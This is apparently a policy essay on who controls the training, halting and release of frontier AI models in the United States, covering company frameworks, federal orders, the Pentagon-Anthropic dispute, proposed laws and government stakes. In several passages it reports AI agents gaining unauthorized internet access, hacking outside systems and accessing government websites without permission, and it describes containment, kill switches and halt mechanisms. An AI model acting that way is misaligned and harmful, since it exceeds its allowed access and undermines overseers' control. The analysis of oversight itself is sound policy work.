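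The objection that the government could take control anyway is harder to answer. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader wrote that after Trump, no foreign government could believe an American guarantee. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since international investors still want American assets and 30-year government bond yields are not especially high by historical standards. But bond yields mostly measure whether investors expect repayment, and are weak evidence of whether a president would let a company refuse an order. The government can also pressure a company without taking its property, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

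Even when property law works, it may protect shareholders' money but not their control, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, and the Supreme Court upheld compensation in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. If the government seized M's weights, shareholders might eventually get a large payment, but the government would keep M.

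Bostrom suggests physical protections as well, such as keeping data centers and weights in several countries. This would make it harder for the government to seize AGI Corp, but also harder to enforce a halt, and it would give spies more sites to target. He also suggests a kill switch that foreign governments could use together. Each would regularly send a coded signal, and the American data centers would run only while enough signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six could shut the data centers down by withholding their signals. The switch is meant to protect investors' rights, but six governments that disliked M's training run could also use it to stop the run.

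### Votes for allied governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give allied governments a formal vote instead. It follows the example of Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries' votes depended on their investment. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15 percent. Deploying a model would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a deployment but couldn't approve one alone. Training runs inside the project aren't listed as major decisions, so a simple majority would settle them. An American president who controlled the country's vote could therefore start training M over the objections of every ally, and would need allied support only to deploy it.

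## Who decides in the United States in 2026

Bostrom describes his model as close to the status quo, which is accurate for decisions about training and release. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Company executives decide, mostly under rules their companies wrote, while the government relies on requests, contracts and investigations.

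### How OpenAI approves a model

Suppose OpenAI is developing a model called M. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, M has to pass one review before staff can use it in their work and another before customers can use it. During training, M has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off the output of M's training job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

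The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In an emergency, most of the delay would probably come earlier, while people worked out what M was doing and whether it was serious. OpenAI's September guidelines help limit that delay because the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert.

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI is now rewriting, explains who approves what. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight," a vague phrase. The framework has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model is heading for "Critical," OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never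 plans to release the model.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the committee, which is made up of directors, could require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The strongest measure in the commitment is halting a release, so it's less clear that the committee could stop a training run.

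OpenAI stopped work on its own initiative twice in September 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 until October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

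These decisions are decent evidence that a company will sometimes stop for safety reasons when stopping is expensive, but much weaker evidence that it will stop in time. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, someone inside the company saw the problem but had no authority to act on it.

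### Two executives at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules have given these decisions to even fewer people. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff would write one report on whether M had reached a dangerous level of ability and another on whether the safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer would then decide whether to go ahead. The company's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would hear about the decision. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its board.

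Two executives applied the policy, but changing it required the board's approval after the board had consulted the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped an earlier promise to hold back training unless it had adequate safeguards ready. The company argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers kept going. That may be true, but a checkpoint that a company can remove when competition gets harder is least reliable under the competitive pressure a national project would face.

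Governments mostly require these companies to disclose information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its plan for complying with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. It covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission first. Under the EU law, the European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU market. The Commission therefore has clearer legal authority to remove M from the European market than anyone in Washington has to remove it from the American one.

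### A federal review under private rules

The federal government looks at some models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, and that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry figures, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

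The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the government should partner with innovators rather than stifle them, and that the "best and safest tech" should be deployed rapidly. A voluntary review fits that aim. If government testers found on day 12 that M could attack power stations, they could tell the company and ask it to wait, but the order would not by itself stop the company from releasing M on day 31.

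The company may have promised to do more, but outsiders can't check because the detailed rules are confidential. The administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on August 4 to clear up confusion about the rules, which stayed private afterward, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish them. The secrecy matters because the rules help determine who decides. If a company has agreed to wait for the government's answer, the government has something close to a right of approval, but if the company has agreed only to hand over the model for 30 days, the government just has a right to be informed. A smaller developer can't plan a release without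 knowing which of these it is expected to accept.

Officials can also ask companies for more than the law requires. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access to be approved customer by customer. No statute gives the government that kind of control over a commercial release, but a company that wants federal contracts and hopes to avoid an investigation has good reasons to comply.

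### Four layers of control and no approver

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, left approval of training and deployment with the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. OpenAI's training pause was still in force when Brockman signed.

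The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
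3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If M breaks out of its testing environment, the first layer should detect the escape, the second should check the repair, and the auditor should ask why the controls failed. The committee should then hear about all of it. But none of them has to approve M's next training run. A committee member could argue that the duty to ensure a fix implies the power to stop M until the fix is ready, and the chief executive could reply that the fix is under way and training can continue. The accord's four layers don't settle that argument, so the company's own charter and policies would have to.

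The accord has no penalties or timeline. It mentions that laws or regulations might eventually be appropriate, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

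It may be enforceable indirectly through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers. If a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked M's controls, the FTC could bring a case. But this would only punish a broken promise after the fact, and wouldn't give the FTC a say in whether M should be trained. A company that said nothing about its controls would also be harder to accuse of deception.

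### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October, has four leaders, all of whom have other jobs: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Stan reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its first assignment has a 120-day deadline in early 2027.

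The Force has no legal powers, so its members can use only the powers of their ordinary jobs. If all four thought M was too dangerous to release, Ferguson could demand documents, Michael could press the company over its defense contracts, Clayton could share intelligence about how foreign governments might use M, and Kupor could help agencies hire people who understand the problem. They could also ask Trump to intervene, but a joint letter telling the company not to release M would not be binding.

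Ferguson's position is especially awkward because he is investigating two of the companies that the Force is supposed to work with. An executive who speaks frankly to him about a failed safety test might be giving evidence to an investigator, which could discourage the early warnings a coordinator needs. But Ferguson is the only one of the four whose agency can impose lasting obligations on a company over how it treats consumers, so the Force would have been even weaker without him.

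### When the Pentagon is the customer

The Pentagon and Anthropic have disagreed over which government uses of the company's models to allow. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to seek contract terms allowing any lawful use of AI models. Anthropic insisted on its exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

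The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. Nobody expects a missile manufacturer to approve each target. Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough to fire weapons without human supervision, and that surveillance law didn't yet account for what AI could do with data the government can already buy. Anthropic plainly knows more than the Pentagon about the safety of its models, but surveillance law is a matter of public policy, and there the Pentagon's objection is harder to answer.

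When the talks failed in late February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The label is normally for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems, and it can cost a company far more than the contract in dispute because other defense contractors have to respond to it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic's refusal therefore protected its own model from uses it objected to, but did little to keep AI out of the Pentagon.

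Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. It judged the financial harm to one company less serious than interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict.

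Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided who controls a model's military uses. Neither Lin nor the appeals court required the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms or Anthropic to sell it on the Pentagon's, so either side could still refuse a deal. The main legal question was how severely the government may punish a company that refuses.

Trump then tried to limit what a company can do after it has sold a model. On June 5 he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to an account from Fudan University, one clause bars suppliers from making certain changes to a service without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations connects the clause to the Anthropic dispute and thinks the White House wants to leave suppliers less room to interrupt, degrade or modify models used on national security missions. The memorandum also makes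 the military and intelligence chains of command responsible for the use of AI.

This makes sense for a commander who is relying on M in the middle of an operation. It is riskier if the company discovers that M has started to ignore its instructions. The engineers who understand the fault would want to switch M off or replace it at once, while the officers who depend on M might want to wait until the operation ends. Without an exception for such cases, the company would lose its right to halt M at about the time M entered its most dangerous use. A contract could let the company suspend M immediately when it finds specific kinds of malfunction, and require the government's consent for anything else.

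### Proposals to move the decision

Several proposals from 2026 would take some of these decisions away from company executives. They cover quite different parts of M's development.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. The safety documents it called for in September would be required only at the reinforcement learning stage, when M's weights would already exist. OpenAI also did not say who would read the documents. The rule would create a right of approval over part of training if a government agency could reject an inadequate document, but a developer's executives would still decide if the developer only had to write one and keep it on file.

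Anthropic has proposed letting regulators block some releases. This government veto over external deployment would be a large change from a voluntary 30-day review. But a rule limited to releases wouldn't affect pre-training or let a regulator stop Anthropic's own staff from using M to design a successor. Those are the stages at which the fewest people have access to the most capable model, so a regulator could end up blocking M long after the company had started using a better model.

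The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would apply much earlier in a system's development. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress itself would make the main decision by refusing everyone permission. The department's officials would still have a lot of discretion, because they would have to judge whether a system had a precursor trait. If an ordinary cabinet secretary ran the department, the president could dismiss them for judging too strictly.

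In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The ban would apply directly to decisions about internal deployment, which most current rules leave to executives. It would be hard to write because AI already produces much of the leading companies' code, so the law would need to distinguish a model that fixes a bug in the training software from one that designs the next model. A company could split the design work into several thousand tasks that each looked like a bug fix. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this problem because it mainly requires disclosure, but it does not cover internal use.

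Nationalization would cover all decisions from the first training run to military use, and by default the president and a cabinet secretary would make them. The partnership with the AI companies that Trump suggested in June was much less definite. It could mean anything from a board seat to a share of the profits, and these would affect M very differently.

### Why a shareholding isn't enough

Suppose the government buys a tenth of the company developing M. Shareholders normally vote on directors, not on training runs, so the government's influence over M depends on how many board seats it can win.

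If the government held a tenth of a company's votes, it may not be able to elect even one director. In an ordinary election for a nine-member board, shareholders vote on each seat separately, so a majority that votes together can win all nine. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. The government would then need more than a tenth of the votes to be sure of one seat. In general, a shareholder needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the votes to be sure of winning *k* of *n* seats. The other eight directors could still outvote the government's director, who would have a duty to the company as well as having to explain decisions to the government.

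The government's 2025 investment in Intel shows that a large stake can come with little control. The government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker without a board seat or special rights to information, and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. An arrangement like this may be a good way to share in a company's profits, but it would not give the government the power to approve a training run.

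OpenAI's ownership also shows that control of a company doesn't depend only on the size of a shareholder's stake. After the restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, but the foundation could appoint and replace directors because it had special voting rights that Microsoft lacked. If the government wanted the right to approve M's training, it would need to negotiate for that right specifically, in the company's charter or in a contract, and it could do so without buying any shares.

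Owning a stake in the company could even make the government a worse judge of safety. If M's release were expected to add $200 billion to the company's value, a 10% stake would gain $20 billion. An official who wanted to delay M would be arguing against a gain to the Treasury, perhaps during a budget negotiation.

### The case against government control

The most common objection to government control is that it would slow down useful technology. This is somewhat persuasive against a general licensing system, in which a hospital's scheduling software might wait in the same queue as M. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only frontier training runs, because very few companies can afford one and a month's review is short compared with the time it takes to build a data center.

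A better objection is that officials at the Energy Department, or at any regulator, don't know enough. If they depend on the company to explain M's test results, they may approve whatever it recommends. A government could hire its own experts, but it would have to compete with companies that pay very high salaries, and it would need to keep those experts through changes of administration.

A more serious objection, supported by the Anthropic dispute, is that the government might use control over AI to punish opponents. A court found that it had probably done this to Anthropic, using a law written to address sabotage. If the same officials had to approve every training run, they could refuse one for political reasons while citing classified safety concerns, and the company would struggle to prove the real motive. In a national project, the government would both use the models and approve them,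 so officials could also approve a dangerous model because the president wanted it for surveillance. At present, a company can refuse to build such a model, and its engineers can resign.

Government policy is also unstable. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025 and brought back a form of government review 17 months later. If a company organized its training around one administration's rules, those rules could be gone within a year or two.

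These objections are strongest against giving one official full control. They do little to justify the present arrangement, in which executives with a large financial interest in a model decide whether it is safe and can rewrite the rules they apply. The risk of political punishment is a reason to limit what officials may consider when they review M, require them to give written reasons, let the company appeal to a court, and allow the government to refuse a dangerous run but not to order one. OpenAI's September pause would have been just as lawful under that system, and the staff who had warned executives months earlier could also have warned the government.
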